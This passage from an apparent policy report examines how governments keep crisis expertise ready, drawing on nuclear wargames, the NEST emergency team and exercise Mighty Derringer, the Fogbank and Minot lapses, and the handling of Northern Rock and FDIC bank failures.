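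Presidents have understandable reasons to stay away from these games. A game takes days, and a president who plays one reveals to everyone present how he or she might decide in a real war. Details can also leak, as they did when the Wall Street Journal published a detailed story about the Ivy League game within weeks. Subordinates may play to please the president, which was one of Weinberger's worries. Reagan hated the thought of having to make such decisions, though his aide Thomas Reed was impressed by how promptly he agreed to take part.

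An exercise with a good stand-in can still test a lot. The Ivy League players found that they needed to prepare better for using the hotline to Moscow. CIA officials who reviewed the exercise complained that nobody had filtered the volume of intelligence reaching Rogers. Another criticism, partly censored but probably about the hotline, was that players had given no thought to the personalities of the people on the other end. Thompson had done that kind of thinking for Kennedy.

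Rogers could not learn on Reagan's behalf. Nitze had said in 1961 that the benefit went mainly to the participants, and in 1982 the most important participant was a former official who would never have to make the decision. The advisers found out how much intelligence Rogers, rather than Reagan, could absorb and which questions he asked. A real decision-maker may also refuse to do what the planners assume, as Jeremy Hunt did in Exercise Cygnus when asked to empty the intensive care wards.

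Refusals of that kind might have been valuable in the 1980s. Reagan's briefing was to cover an option to spare Soviet cities, but according to Frank Miller, a former Pentagon official, military planners had defined "city" so that the cities would have been obliterated anyway. A president who insisted on that option in an exercise might have exposed the problem, if somebody had checked the actual targets.

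Weinberger took part through a stand-in, so the real decision-maker did the learning, as Nitze wanted. Because the other players did not know the secretary was involved, they were less likely to flatter him. But they also could not get to know him through the game, so the method does little to build the trust that advisers need in a crisis.

### Games in 2025 and 2026

James Anderson argued in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (2022) that senior American leaders, especially civilians, needed to prepare better for nuclear crises. He noted that the Pentagon runs plenty of wargames, but that they are often narrow and mostly develop officers and their staffs.

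More recent work suggests that the gap persists. CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (2026) reports on a workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The people playing the United States and its allies had no agreed framework for working out options, apart from some ideas about deterrence in a 2006 military concept. They also tended to think in Cold War terms and to rely on threats of escalation without a clear account of how to control it. A newly elected president would presumably be less prepared than these players, who had a professional interest in the subject.

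Frank Jones wants American military colleges to teach how Chinese leaders think and decide, on the grounds that Proud Prophet's players misread the Soviet Union. He also objects to exercises that stop when someone decides to use a nuclear weapon, because the players never have to decide what to do next.

Researchers are also trying to get firmer evidence from games. A War on the Rocks article proposes running them like scientific experiments, repeating each game many times, changing one thing at a time, and calibrating any AI players. That would address Nitze's objection that a single run proves little. It would not help much to prepare leaders, because an experiment needs far more players and repetitions than any president or cabinet could supply, and most of the players will never have to advise on a real nuclear crisis.

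## Nuclear emergency scientists and weapons knowledge after the Cold War

Some nuclear emergencies begin with a technical question that crisis games don't prepare a president to answer, such as whether an extortionist really has a bomb. In May 1974 someone using the name Captain Midnight demanded $200,000 and threatened to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston. The United States employed thousands of people who understood nuclear weapons, but it had no team to search a city for one. William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had to assemble a team at once.

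According to WGCU News' *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024), the scientists missed flights, had trouble with their equipment and never got further than an airbase near Boston. The FBI left a bag of fake banknotes, nobody collected it, and officials decided the threat was a hoax. In November the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons programme, made its Nevada office responsible for such threats, and that office set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST). NEST is now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team and is part of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

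### Experts with another job

Richelson (2009) explains in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* that NEST's members kept their ordinary posts in weapons design, radiation safety, computing and other fields. They took part in exercises and agreed to deploy in a real crisis. The arrangement has lasted, and NNSA (2024) describes a physical scientist at its Los Alamos office who is also on call for accidents involving radioactive materials. Sandia Lab News compares the group that recovers damaged nuclear weapons to a volunteer fire department. Its experts take turns being on call, and it can expand to about 50 people.

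This model avoids much of the expense of keeping a team that is idle in most years, because the laboratories would employ most of these people anyway. It also lets the government send more people when an emergency is large. By 1996 NEST could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment to an incident, although its largest real deployment had involved 45 people.

Much of NEST's early work was advising on whether to deploy. Between 1974 and 1996 it evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents, only about a dozen of which required it to deploy. In 1979 an employee of a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, took some low-enriched uranium and sent a letter demanding money for its return. NEST had a psycholinguist from Syracuse University study the letter for clues about the writer. In other cases the assessors could often tell the FBI that a threat was not credible,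 so the city avoided a search and possibly a panic.

Minor incidents now give the team regular practice. Its head, Wendin Smith, said in a 2024 NPR interview republished by WGCU News that about once a week an unexplained event led to a deployment or a local responder called with a question. One call concerned a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park, which turned out to be the urine of someone who had recently had a medical scan. NEST also looks for radiation at big public events, and NNSA's *NEST* (2026) describes a summer that included World Cup matches in 11 American cities. NEST's aircraft crews can be in the air within four hours of a call. Laboratory physicists on a round-the-clock rota interpret detector readings from the field, and in 2008 they usually answered within an hour.

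Such work keeps the team practised at finding and identifying radioactive material and at working with the police. It does not teach its members to disable a nuclear bomb, which NEST has never had to do, as far as the public record shows. For that, they depend on rehearsals and on what they learn at the weapons laboratories.

### Mighty Derringer

The best-documented rehearsal is Mighty Derringer, held from 3 to 12 December 1986. The National Security Archive's *The MIGHTY DERRINGER Nuclear Exercise of 1986* (2012) made many of the exercise's papers public. The National Security Council sponsored the exercise, and the Nevada Test Site stood in for a foreign country (Borg, 1986, *Exercise MIGHTY DERRINGER*). In the scenario, terrorists had stolen two nuclear devices from a developing country and hidden one abroad and one in Indianapolis (Smale, 1987, *Trip Report, December 7 to 13, Camp Atterbury,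 (Indianapolis), Indiana*).

More than 400 players and controllers took part in the American half. Its controller was William Chambers, apparently the same physicist who had assembled the Boston team. His *"Quick Look" Report, Mighty Derringer CONUS* (1986) describes search teams moving through the city with handheld and van-mounted detectors, looking for a radioactive source that stood in for the bomb. They found it, but organisers then removed it, and the teams failed to confirm the detection on later passes because of a misunderstanding about signals. The FBI's hostage rescue team stormed a building at a nearby military camp, and the scientists went through the steps of disabling the device. They finished sooner than scripted, but the organisers still wanted to practise the aftermath, so they simulated an explosion in Indianapolis. FEMA's *Report on Montrev/Indianapolis Terrorist Situation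 (No. 3)* (1986) put the explosion at one kiloton, with total devastation over 20 square blocks.

The scientists' technical work went fairly well, and most of the problems concerned authority and information. Duncan (1987), in *Mighty Derringer Report*, found that the Energy and Defense departments had no agreed policy on who commanded the area around the bomb once it was safe for scientists to enter. Two technical organisations could therefore have given the FBI conflicting recommendations. Senior officials on the spot settled the matter sensibly, but Duncan warned against relying on that in a real emergency. Key people often had different information, and two organisations sometimes worked on the same problem at the same time and reached different results.

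Some obstacles were mundane. Jessen (1987), in *Mighty Derringer Critique*, complains that an Energy Department communications centre closed at the end of the working day, which cut off classified messages on one network. Laboratory intelligence specialists could not enter the intelligence centres on site because there was no procedure for certifying their special access. Duncan also wanted NEST to send a senior expert to department headquarters in any real deployment, to explain what the scientists were doing and get decisions quickly. He considered this important enough to name the people in advance.

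Nobody had settled who would be in charge after a nuclear explosion. The FBI led before an explosion, but afterwards FEMA could only coordinate other agencies unless the president declared a disaster or gave it more authority. FEMA advised against a declaration because the law would then have limited federal funding to 75 per cent. FEMA's representatives were not eager to be in charge, according to Nelson's *Mighty Derringer Meeting at FBI Headquarters* (1986). Everyone liked the idea of putting a senior White House appointee in charge, and Nelson urged the National Security Council to start on an agreement while people still remembered the arguments. The 2019 Crimson Contagion pandemic exercise similarly found that the lead agency lacked the power to direct the others.

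Duncan also noticed that many of NEST's founding members held key positions and were close to retirement. He recommended listing the team's rarest skills, choosing understudies, and putting them in those roles in the next big exercise while the older members could still coach them. Mighty Derringer had unintentionally given newcomers such practice. Jessen thought that organisers had used too many veterans as controllers, which left inexperienced people to play. But a controller is busy feeding in problems and has little time to coach.

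Organisers can also judge their own exercise too favourably. In October 1994 NEST, the FBI and others searched New Orleans for hidden nuclear devices in an exercise called Mirage Gold. The Nevada office's after-action report was positive, but Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official directly responsible for NEST, doubted the exercise's integrity and credibility and asked for a full review of the team. A former Livermore laboratory official led the review, which covered everything from training to who had authority to make decisions in the field.

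### Design judgment without nuclear tests

By then the daily work at the laboratories had changed. The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Until then, designers could check their predictions of how a device would behave by exploding it under the Nevada desert. Congress then required a programme to maintain the weapons without testing, as described in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

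The programme, called stockpile stewardship, relies heavily on computer simulation. Designers check their models against the records of more than 1,000 past tests, then use them to judge whether an ageing part still works. They also run subcritical experiments, which use explosives to compress plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA carried out one of these, Twin Peaks, in 2024. That year the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, produced a record 5.2 megajoules of fusion energy. Its fusion experiments let scientists study some of the physics of a thermonuclear weapon, but 5.2 megajoules is roughly the energy in a kilogram of TNT, so scientists still need models to apply the results to a warhead.

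The laboratories also tried to pass on knowledge directly. They recorded interviews with retiring designers and organised old test data and drawings into archives. Los Alamos created a multi-year course in which veterans taught new designers, and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most non-nuclear parts, began a weapon internship in 1998. Livermore reviews Los Alamos's work on some weapons, so designers still have to defend their judgment to experts qualified to challenge it.

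None of this fully replaces a test. A young designer who simulates an explosion from 1975 can compare the answer with the record, but someone who knew the result may have already adjusted the model to fit it. Every year since the 1990s, the laboratory directors have told the president whether the weapons remain reliable without testing, and so far they have not asked to resume it. Their assessments are reassuring, but they rely on the same expert judgment that is hard to check without tests.

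### Can a country forget how to make a bomb?

Three years after the last US nuclear test, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons could be at least partly uninvented. They drew on interviews with designers and on the history of several countries' programmes. The computer codes of the time simplified the physics, and experienced designers had learned from tests and older colleagues where the codes went wrong and how far to trust them. In MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, if design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, much of this judgment would be lost even though the documents survived, and anyone who started again would be partly reinventing the bomb. They thought that a test ban could have some of this effect even if the weapons remained.

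History gives them some support. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still did not test its own until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to wartime Los Alamos, but did not test a bomb until 1952. These cases are less clear than they look, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge of the design.

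An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests that a crude nuclear weapon requires less tacit knowledge than a compact modern warhead. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. When they proposed testing a component, experienced staff told them what the result would have been. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, although the staff's answers helped them and nobody built the bomb. Later designers also have far better computers and know from the start that a bomb is possible.

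The argument is therefore more convincing about delay and lost refinement than about permanent forgetting. This is still serious for an emergency team, because scientists facing an unfamiliar bomb have only hours to judge how it might work and what could set it off, while the country might need three years to relearn the subject.

### Fogbank

NNSA found out how long relearning can take when it tried to make Fogbank, a secret material in the submarine-carried W76 warhead. The United States had made Fogbank in the 1980s, but when the programme to refurbish the warhead began in 2000, few records of the process remained, almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and the old plant was gone apart from a small pilot facility. NNSA recognised the problem at once and made a sensible plan. GAO compares that plan with what NNSA did.

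| NNSA's plan | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process | The plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules that the warhead's programme manager had no authority to settle |
| Practise in the pilot plant while builders finished the new one | Money ran out after 2003 when NNSA moved it to other weapons; work resumed in 2004, but staff did less than planned |
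| Develop a substitute that was easier to make | NNSA dropped the idea in 2000, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, and returned to it only in 2007 |

In March 2007, the final batches were found to have faults. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

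Fogbank is a popular example of lost knowledge, but some arms control specialists dispute that reading. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's findings show terrible mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also blames NNSA's management and points out that a different component caused a later delay to the warhead that a newspaper had linked to Fogbank.

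They are largely right about the delay. GAO notes that the new plant started a year late, which matches the warhead's delay. But GAO also states that NNSA began without the knowledge, expertise or facilities to make Fogbank. Better managers would have kept to the schedule, but even that schedule allowed two years for relearning the process.

The cause of the fault complicates the tacit-knowledge argument. In 2009 Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained that the original process had left an essential impurity in the material. Modern workers removed it by using a cleaner ingredient. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even good mentoring could not have passed that knowledge on. Continuous production might have preserved the impurity without anyone understanding why, or at least revealed the problem while the old staff were still there to help.

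GAO's report also covers a second weapon, the B61 bomb, on which the military's own expertise had declined. NNSA spent time and money testing a material under conditions that came from 1960s requirements and that the armed forces no longer used. The military took four years to say so and formally change the requirement. The Air Force officer overseeing the work lacked the technical and managerial expertise for it, and the service did not object that tests were missing until production was about to begin.

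### The flight from Minot

A more alarming lapse in the Air Force came on 29 August 2007 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, where airmen were preparing cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana to be retired. The missiles should have carried no nuclear warheads, but six did. The crews that took those six out of storage, towed them and loaded them onto a B-52 bomber skipped the required checks or did them badly, and an officer on the aircraft inspected only the missiles under the other wing. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight and flew to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before airmen at Barksdale noticed the warheads.

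These people handled nuclear weapons for a living, and their unit had written procedures for every step. In 2008 the Air Force also learned that it had mistakenly sent nuclear missile fuses to Taiwan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the service's two most senior leaders and asked James Schlesinger, who had held the same post in the 1970s, to lead a task force on what had gone wrong.

Schlesinger's task force (2008) blamed a long decline in the attention and status the Air Force gave nuclear work. In 1992 it had abolished Strategic Air Command, whose main purpose was nuclear war, and divided its bombers and missiles between commands with other priorities. Bomber crews spent most of their time on conventional missions, which mattered more in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lower-ranking officers took over nuclear posts, and ambitious people had less reason to want them. The task force recommended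 putting the nuclear forces under one command again, and the Air Force created Global Strike Command in 2009.

It is difficult to prove such an explanation from an accident, since other bases were neglected in the same way and did not lose track of their warheads. But several groups had to fail one after another for the mistake to happen, which fits a general loss of seriousness better than one careless crew. The new command did not quickly fix the status problem. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests.

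NEST's members and the Minot crews both did nuclear work every day, so a related daily job is not enough by itself to keep people ready. When a NEST scientist works out what is in a puddle, the answer could be wrong, and colleagues can see whether it is. An airman who has checked a thousand missiles, and usually found that they match the paperwork, learns mainly that the check seems unnecessary.

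### Dismissals, recalls and departures

In February 2025, during the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service, NNSA dismissed many of its probationary employees, most of them fairly new to their posts. The Associated Press reported that up to 350 people lost their jobs, while the Energy Department said it was fewer than 50. Officials began to reverse the decision within about a day, but some of the staff were hard to reach because they had already lost access to their work email. According to the Associated Press, NNSA withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals.

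Less visible staff losses did more lasting harm. NNSA had struggled to recruit for years, and by 2024 members of Congress were worried about its ability to hire and keep staff (Fink, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2024). It then made some progress, and its federal workforce reached 1,991 early in the 2025 fiscal year. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, found that the number had fallen by 236, or 11.9 per cent, by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. The agency hired very few people during 2025. Those who left included nuclear engineers and contract specialists, and most chose to retire or resign. NNSA also stopped the workforce planning it had promised after an earlier audit.

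The cuts came when NNSA had more work than at any time since the Cold War, including a $200 billion programme to modernise weapons and their factories. In 2024 GAO counted about 1,800 federal staff overseeing more than 55,000 contractor employees, or about 31 for each official. By 2026 the ratio was about 40 to one. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that GAO found NNSA had reduced its oversight of how sites protect nuclear material.

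These figures are less informative about NEST or the designers, because most of the laboratories' scientists work for contractors, whose numbers have grown. The modernisation programme also gives younger staff new warheads to work on beside experienced colleagues, an opportunity the previous generation lacked. As a modest check on whether NEST is losing people, NNSA has since 2024 asked all the team's programmes to stop each year on 18 November, the anniversary of the founding memo, and review recruitment and retention. Duncan had suggested an inventory of the skills of staff nearing retirement 37 years before these reviews began.

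## Handling failed banks in Britain and the United States

Unlike NEST's scientists, officials who handle failing banks get regular practice only while banks are failing. In 2004 British officials rehearsed a bank crisis and found that the law gave them no good way to deal with a large insolvent bank. The law had still not changed three years later, when customers queued outside Northern Rock branches. The United States had suitable laws, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had long experience of using them, but by 2007 many of the people with that experience had left.

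### The 2004 exercise

Three bodies shared responsibility for financial stability in Britain. The Financial Services Authority supervised banks, the Bank of England could lend to them in an emergency, and the Treasury decided whether to put public money at risk. In 2004 they began running joint exercises, and in one of the first they considered what they could do if a major institution ran short of cash. The fullest official account is in *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for parliament.

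A bank can run out of cash while its assets are still worth more than its debts, and a central bank can then lend to it. If its assets no longer cover its debts, the bank is insolvent, and somebody has to decide who bears the loss. The exercise did not directly test an insolvency, but officials noted in their write-up that thinking was "relatively undeveloped" on how to deal with an insolvent bank whose collapse would harm others, and on who would do it. In 2005 the three authorities concluded that under existing law they could effectively only bail out such a bank or let it fail and cope with the consequences.

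Letting the bank fail was a poor option because British law treated a failed bank like any other insolvent business. Depositors would have been ordinary creditors, waiting months for their savings while customers of other banks wondered whether to withdraw theirs.

The authorities agreed a programme of work in September 2005. After more exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, they decided to develop a special form of administration for banks. In May 2007 they agreed to write a consultation document. They published a discussion paper in October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock.

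According to the National Audit Office, in a "benign economic environment" the Treasury considered this work less of a priority than its other plans for financial crises. The authorities did still run exercises. MPA's *Resilience of financial sector enhanced* describes one in which about 70 firms spent six weeks working through five months of a simulated flu pandemic. Such an exercise mostly tests whether firms can keep operating. Firms can work on that themselves, but only parliament could change insolvency law.

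The UK government emphasised that difficulty in its July 2009 reply to MPs, arguing that winning support for new legislation would have taken time. It also accepted, in retrospect, that officials had not pursued the matter with "sufficient vigour". The first point has some merit, since a bill to let ministers take over banks would have alarmed a profitable industry for no obvious reason. But the Treasury did not need anyone's permission to draft one. In September 2007 no suitable law existed even in draft, and in February 2008 parliament passed one within days of the decision to nationalise. A draft would have been an easy precaution, like the briefing paper on South Korea that nobody wrote after Exercise Alice.

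### Did the exercise single out Northern Rock?

In May 2009 the Financial Times reported that the 2004 exercise had centred on Northern Rock and HBOS, then Britain's largest mortgage lender. According to the article, reproduced in Dollars & Sense's *Failed Stress Tests...in 2004* (2009), regulators chose the scenario because they worried about banks that relied on borrowing from other institutions instead of on customers' savings. Several unnamed people told the newspaper that regulators had seen the danger but concluded that they could not force profitable, growing banks to change.

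Ministers and officials had maintained that nobody could have foreseen the collapse. The National Audit Office's account of the exercise, published two months before the article, does not name any bank. Regulators confirmed to the Financial Times that the two banks were central to the exercise, but spokespeople for the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority said the aim was to find weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail.

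These accounts are compatible, because the organisers could have chosen Northern Rock as a realistic example without expecting it to fail. The Bank of England and the Treasury had not released the exercise papers when the newspaper asked for them, so the claim about what regulators concluded rests on the unnamed sources. If the article is right, though, officials knew what sort of bank was most exposed as well as what was wrong with the law, which makes the slow progress after 2005 harder to excuse.

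### From the run to nationalisation

By 2007 Northern Rock was the fifth-largest mortgage lender in Britain. It raised more than 70 per cent of its funding from other financial institutions and investors, compared with about 50 per cent for the average British bank. That August, bad mortgage debts in the United States made lenders everywhere cautious, and Northern Rock struggled to renew its borrowing. On 13 September news got out that the Bank of England would lend to it, and over the next few days customers withdrew £4.6 billion. *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008) describes this as the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. On 17 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee deposits, and the queues of customers disappeared.

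The committee of MPs thought the government was right to support the bank but had prepared badly. After deciding on the loan, the authorities took days to finalise and announce it, when they should have taken hours. Their senior officials had not planned how to announce a guarantee, even though the compensation scheme of the time left small savers to bear part of any loss and so gave them good reason to queue. None of this required a new law, and officials could have prepared the guarantee in August.

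The legal gap mattered more once the queues had gone, as the Treasury looked for a lasting solution.

- Letting Northern Rock go into administration would have locked depositors out of their accounts for months. The Treasury and its advisers estimated the potential loss to taxpayers at between £2 billion and £10 billion.
- Winding the bank down would have meant repaying everyone, but Northern Rock closed accounts by hand. It expected to need up to 10 to 12 weeks and to make mistakes in about a quarter of cases.
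- Nationalisation would have given the Treasury control, but it had no power to nationalise a bank.

The Treasury set up a small team in September to work on nationalisation, but preferred a private buyer. Its lawyers warned it not to act as though it were running the company, so it left Northern Rock to conduct the sale, with three sets of financial advisers. Bidders complained of confusion, and none of them could raise the money. The Treasury then offered to guarantee bonds that would finance a purchase. It received two detailed bids, which it estimated would require a public subsidy of £1.9 billion to £2.2 billion, compared with £1.3 billion for three years of public ownership. It announced nationalisation on 17 February 2008 and took ownership of the bank five days later.

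Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, later told MPs that there had been "five months of drift", according to City A.M.'s *Treasury official regrets slow Northern Rock nationalisation*. John Gieve, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, put more of the blame on the law. In *Seven lessons from the last three years*, Gieve (2009) argued that the main problem came after the first rescue, when the authorities lacked the legal powers to finish the job quickly. Gieve had helped to handle the crisis, so he had an interest in blaming the law. The Treasury also chose to pursue a private sale for months, though partly because the law gave it no quick way to transfer the deposits to another bank, as the FDIC routinely did.

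### A small team and expensive advisers

Before the crisis, the Treasury's financial stability team had a senior civil servant and 16 officials. By mid-October 2007, about 24 people were working on Northern Rock alone, led by John Kingman, the second permanent secretary. People who dealt with the Treasury told the National Audit Office that having one senior person in charge made the Treasury's position much clearer. Some of the staff had useful experience, for example from the 2003 rescue of the power company British Energy.

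Turnover was a problem at the level below. Three people in succession led the team, with a short gap before the third arrived in May 2008. Outsiders praised the officials' talent but found it hard to work with people who were still learning what their predecessors had known. The Treasury also had not filed its electronic records properly, and later spent a lot of time assembling them for lawyers and auditors. It therefore lost some institutional memory during the crisis, a loss that a standing team might have prevented.

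The shortage of skills was evident when the Treasury approved Northern Rock's business plan in March 2008. The main forecast assumed house prices would fall by 5 per cent that year. Trading in house-price futures already implied a fall of about 8 per cent, and the actual fall was 13.5 per cent. The bank lost £585 million in the first half of 2008, more than twice the forecast. The Treasury replied that it had also tested a 20 per cent fall and that few people had expected conditions to get so bad. The Public Accounts Committee's *Creation and Sale of Northern Rock plc* nevertheless concluded that the Treasury "lacked the skills to understand Northern Rock".

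The Treasury bought in much of the expertise it needed. By March 2009 the three authorities' bill for professional advice had reached almost £27 million, including more than £9 million for lawyers. The Treasury could hire the law firm Slaughter & May quickly because the government had already agreed terms with it, although the Treasury paid 15 per cent above the usual rates for advice on call. Agreeing terms with Goldman Sachs, the investment bank that analysed the options, took longer. The bank started work in September 2007, but the letter of engagement was not signed until November and its fees were not agreed until January. The agreement included a success fee of up to £4 million but did not define success. The Treasury did not pay that fee, and Goldman Sachs received £3.85 million in other fees and expenses.

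Goldman Sachs also regarded its financial models as its own property, and the Treasury did not ask to see them. The Treasury told MPs that it did not need to rework the models because it had tested their assumptions and results. Testing assumptions can reveal an implausible house-price forecast but may miss a mistake in the calculations. The estimated saving from nationalisation was only £600 million to £900 million and depended on what a buyer might pay for the bank years later, so a modest error could have changed the ranking of the options. The Treasury also doubted that the buyers could complete their bids, which was another good reason to reject them.

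### A weekend in September 2008

When Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, got into trouble, the Treasury could use what it had learned. This time the authorities had been watching the bank, had researched possible buyers and had the emergency law passed for Northern Rock. On Saturday 27 September 2008 the Financial Services Authority decided that the bank could no longer take deposits. By Monday the Spanish-owned Abbey National had bought its savings accounts and branches in a competitive sale, and the Treasury had nationalised the rest. Morgan Stanley advised the Treasury for a fixed fee of £1.5 million and shared its models.

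Officials dealt with Bradford & Bingley in a weekend, after taking five months over Northern Rock. Bradford & Bingley relied more on ordinary savings, which another bank would want to buy, and by the autumn of 2008 people already accepted that banks could fail. But officials also had the legal power to act, knew the options and had recently done similar work. It is difficult to say which of these three advantages helped most.

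Parliament made the powers permanent in the Banking Act 2009. The Financial Services Authority could trigger a special process before a bank became insolvent. The Bank of England could then sell all or part of the bank, move it into a temporary "bridge bank" owned by the Bank of England, or wind it up under a procedure designed to protect depositors. Temporary nationalisation remained available if none of these was enough.

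In *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the Public Accounts Committee said that "the Treasury must never again be so ill-prepared" and called for officials to act quickly on weaknesses that exercises revealed. Seven years later, Exercise Cygnus showed the same problem of unfinished actions in pandemic planning. Nobody had made sure that the Department of Health learned the lesson that the Treasury had learned about banks.

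### How the FDIC closes a bank

American bank failures are more routine. When a bank is running out of capital, the FDIC usually has up to 90 days to prepare. It quietly invites approved banks to bid for some or all of the failing bank, and the bids typically arrive about a week before the planned closure. By law, the FDIC must normally accept the bid that costs the deposit insurance fund least. The bank's regulator then closes the bank, often on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC as receiver to take charge of everything the bank owned and owed. The buyer takes over the deposits, and most customers notice little change apart from the bank's new name.

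Finding a buyer takes a few skilled people. Most of the work comes afterwards, when the receiver has to manage and sell the loans the buyer did not want, pay creditors, and decide whether to sue the people who ran the bank.

The FDIC handled more than 1,600 bank failures between 1980 and 1994, and a temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, resolved nearly 750 savings and loan associations. At the start of the 1990s, the two together employed more than 20,000 people. *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter in *Crisis and Response*, the FDIC's history of the later crisis, describes the subsequent cuts to permanent staff as lengthy, disruptive and bad for morale. Managers concluded that they should sell failed banks' assets quickly and avoid hiring permanent staff for temporary work.

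By 2007 the FDIC had about 4,500 employees. It knew it might be short of people if many banks failed at once, but it accepted the risk because that seemed unlikely. This was more deliberate than the Treasury's neglect of bank insolvency, and it was defensible on the evidence available then. No insured bank failed between the middle of 2004 and February 2007, and the agency would have struggled to justify hundreds of idle liquidators to the banks whose premiums fund it.

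### Plans for a rapid expansion

In 2002 the FDIC's resolutions division completed a readiness plan for a return of bank failures. The agency's inspector general later reviewed it. Planners estimated how many more people the division would need in three scenarios, identified staff elsewhere in the agency with similar skills, and arranged for other divisions to lend them for up to 90 days. They also looked into hiring former employees on individual contracts. In 2005 the federal personnel office agreed that the FDIC could waive certain restrictions on rehiring retired civil servants during a crisis. Another programme trained employees in several kinds of work and gave the resolutions division first call on them when failures rose.

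From 1999 the FDIC also simulated large bank failures, sometimes with other regulators. These simulations led to new rules, including one on how banks should organise their records so that the FDIC could pay insured customers promptly. But the FDIC did not publish that rule until July 2008, the month in which IndyMac, a large Californian lender, suddenly failed. Two related rules followed in December 2008 and February 2009. American officials were therefore not much faster than the British at turning exercises into regulations, but they were in a better position because they already had the basic powers to take over and sell a bank.

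The crisis was worse and developed faster than the FDIC had planned for. Between 2008 and 2013, 489 banks with $686 billion in total assets failed, costing the FDIC an estimated $72.5 billion. The table combines the FDIC's failure counts with staffing figures from the Partnership for Public Service, a group that studies the federal workforce, and from American Banker's *FDIC budget slowly returning to pre-crisis levels* (2012).

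| Year | Bank failures | Staff in the resolutions division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 25 | 227 before the expansion |
| 2010 | 157 | More than 2,100 |
| 2013 | 24 | 1,463 budgeted posts |

The division had grown more than ninefold in about two years. The FDIC opened temporary offices in Chicago, Jacksonville and Irvine, and each hired hundreds of people within six months. Many of the recruits had worked as regulators or liquidators in earlier downturns, so they needed less training than newcomers. By 2011, 80 per cent of the division's staff were on fixed-term appointments, which let the agency shrink again without repeating the painful cuts of the 1990s. The reduction planned for 2013 fell almost entirely on non-permanent posts.

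Contractors did much of the remaining work. At the end of 2012 the FDIC was still managing 466 receiverships with about $17 billion in assets, and its Office of Inspector General noted that the agency relied on contractors for the day-to-day management of many of them. Permanent staff had to supervise the contractors, so the agency still needed some expertise of its own, though less than it would have without outsourcing. The FDIC also passed work to the banks that bought failed ones. It promised to cover part of the future losses on certain loans, which persuaded buyers to take loans that FDIC staff would otherwise have had to manage.

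This expansion is probably the best example of surge capacity in any of the older fields, though much of the account comes from the FDIC itself. It worked partly because the earlier crisis was recent enough for experienced staff to return. A liquidator who was 45 when that crisis ended in 1994 was only 59 in 2008. After a gap of 30 years, few of those people could have returned, and an agreement on rehiring retirees would have been of little use. Rapid hiring was also easier because someone who can value a portfolio of property loans in private business can do much the same for a receivership.

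### Rehearsals across the Atlantic

The 2008 crisis also showed how hard it was to deal with failing banks that operated in many countries. If British and American regulators each tried to protect their own depositors, they could seize parts of the same bank and make its collapse worse. In October 2014 the officials who would have to manage such a failure met at the FDIC in Washington to talk through the collapse of a large international bank. They included the American treasury secretary, Jack Lew, the British chancellor, George Osborne, and the heads of both central banks and the FDIC. Later exercises also involved euro-area authorities.

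Unlike the nuclear exercise, which used a stand-in for Reagan, this one let the actual decision-makers hear directly what their counterparts would be willing to do. But Osborne left office in 2016 and Lew in January 2017, so the benefit of their taking part lasted less than three years, and the exercise had to be repeated for their successors.

In 2015 the Commons Public Administration Committee complained that the British authorities still ran too few realistic simulations of a bank collapse, according to BBC News' *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?*. In The Herald's *Key financial lessons not learned*, a Treasury spokeswoman replied that the committee had focused on Whitehall procedures and "entirely missed the point", because the government had already learned the lessons of the crisis. The Treasury had changed the law, but the committee was asking whether people had practised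 using it in an unexpected kind of crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, failed unexpectedly in March 2023. On Thursday 9 March its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next morning. The FDIC had no time to find a buyer, and most of the deposits were above its $250,000 insurance limit. On Sunday the authorities used an emergency exception to protect all depositors there and at Signature Bank in New York, which had just failed too. The FDIC put each bank into a bridge bank and sold Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and loans to another American bank two weeks later.

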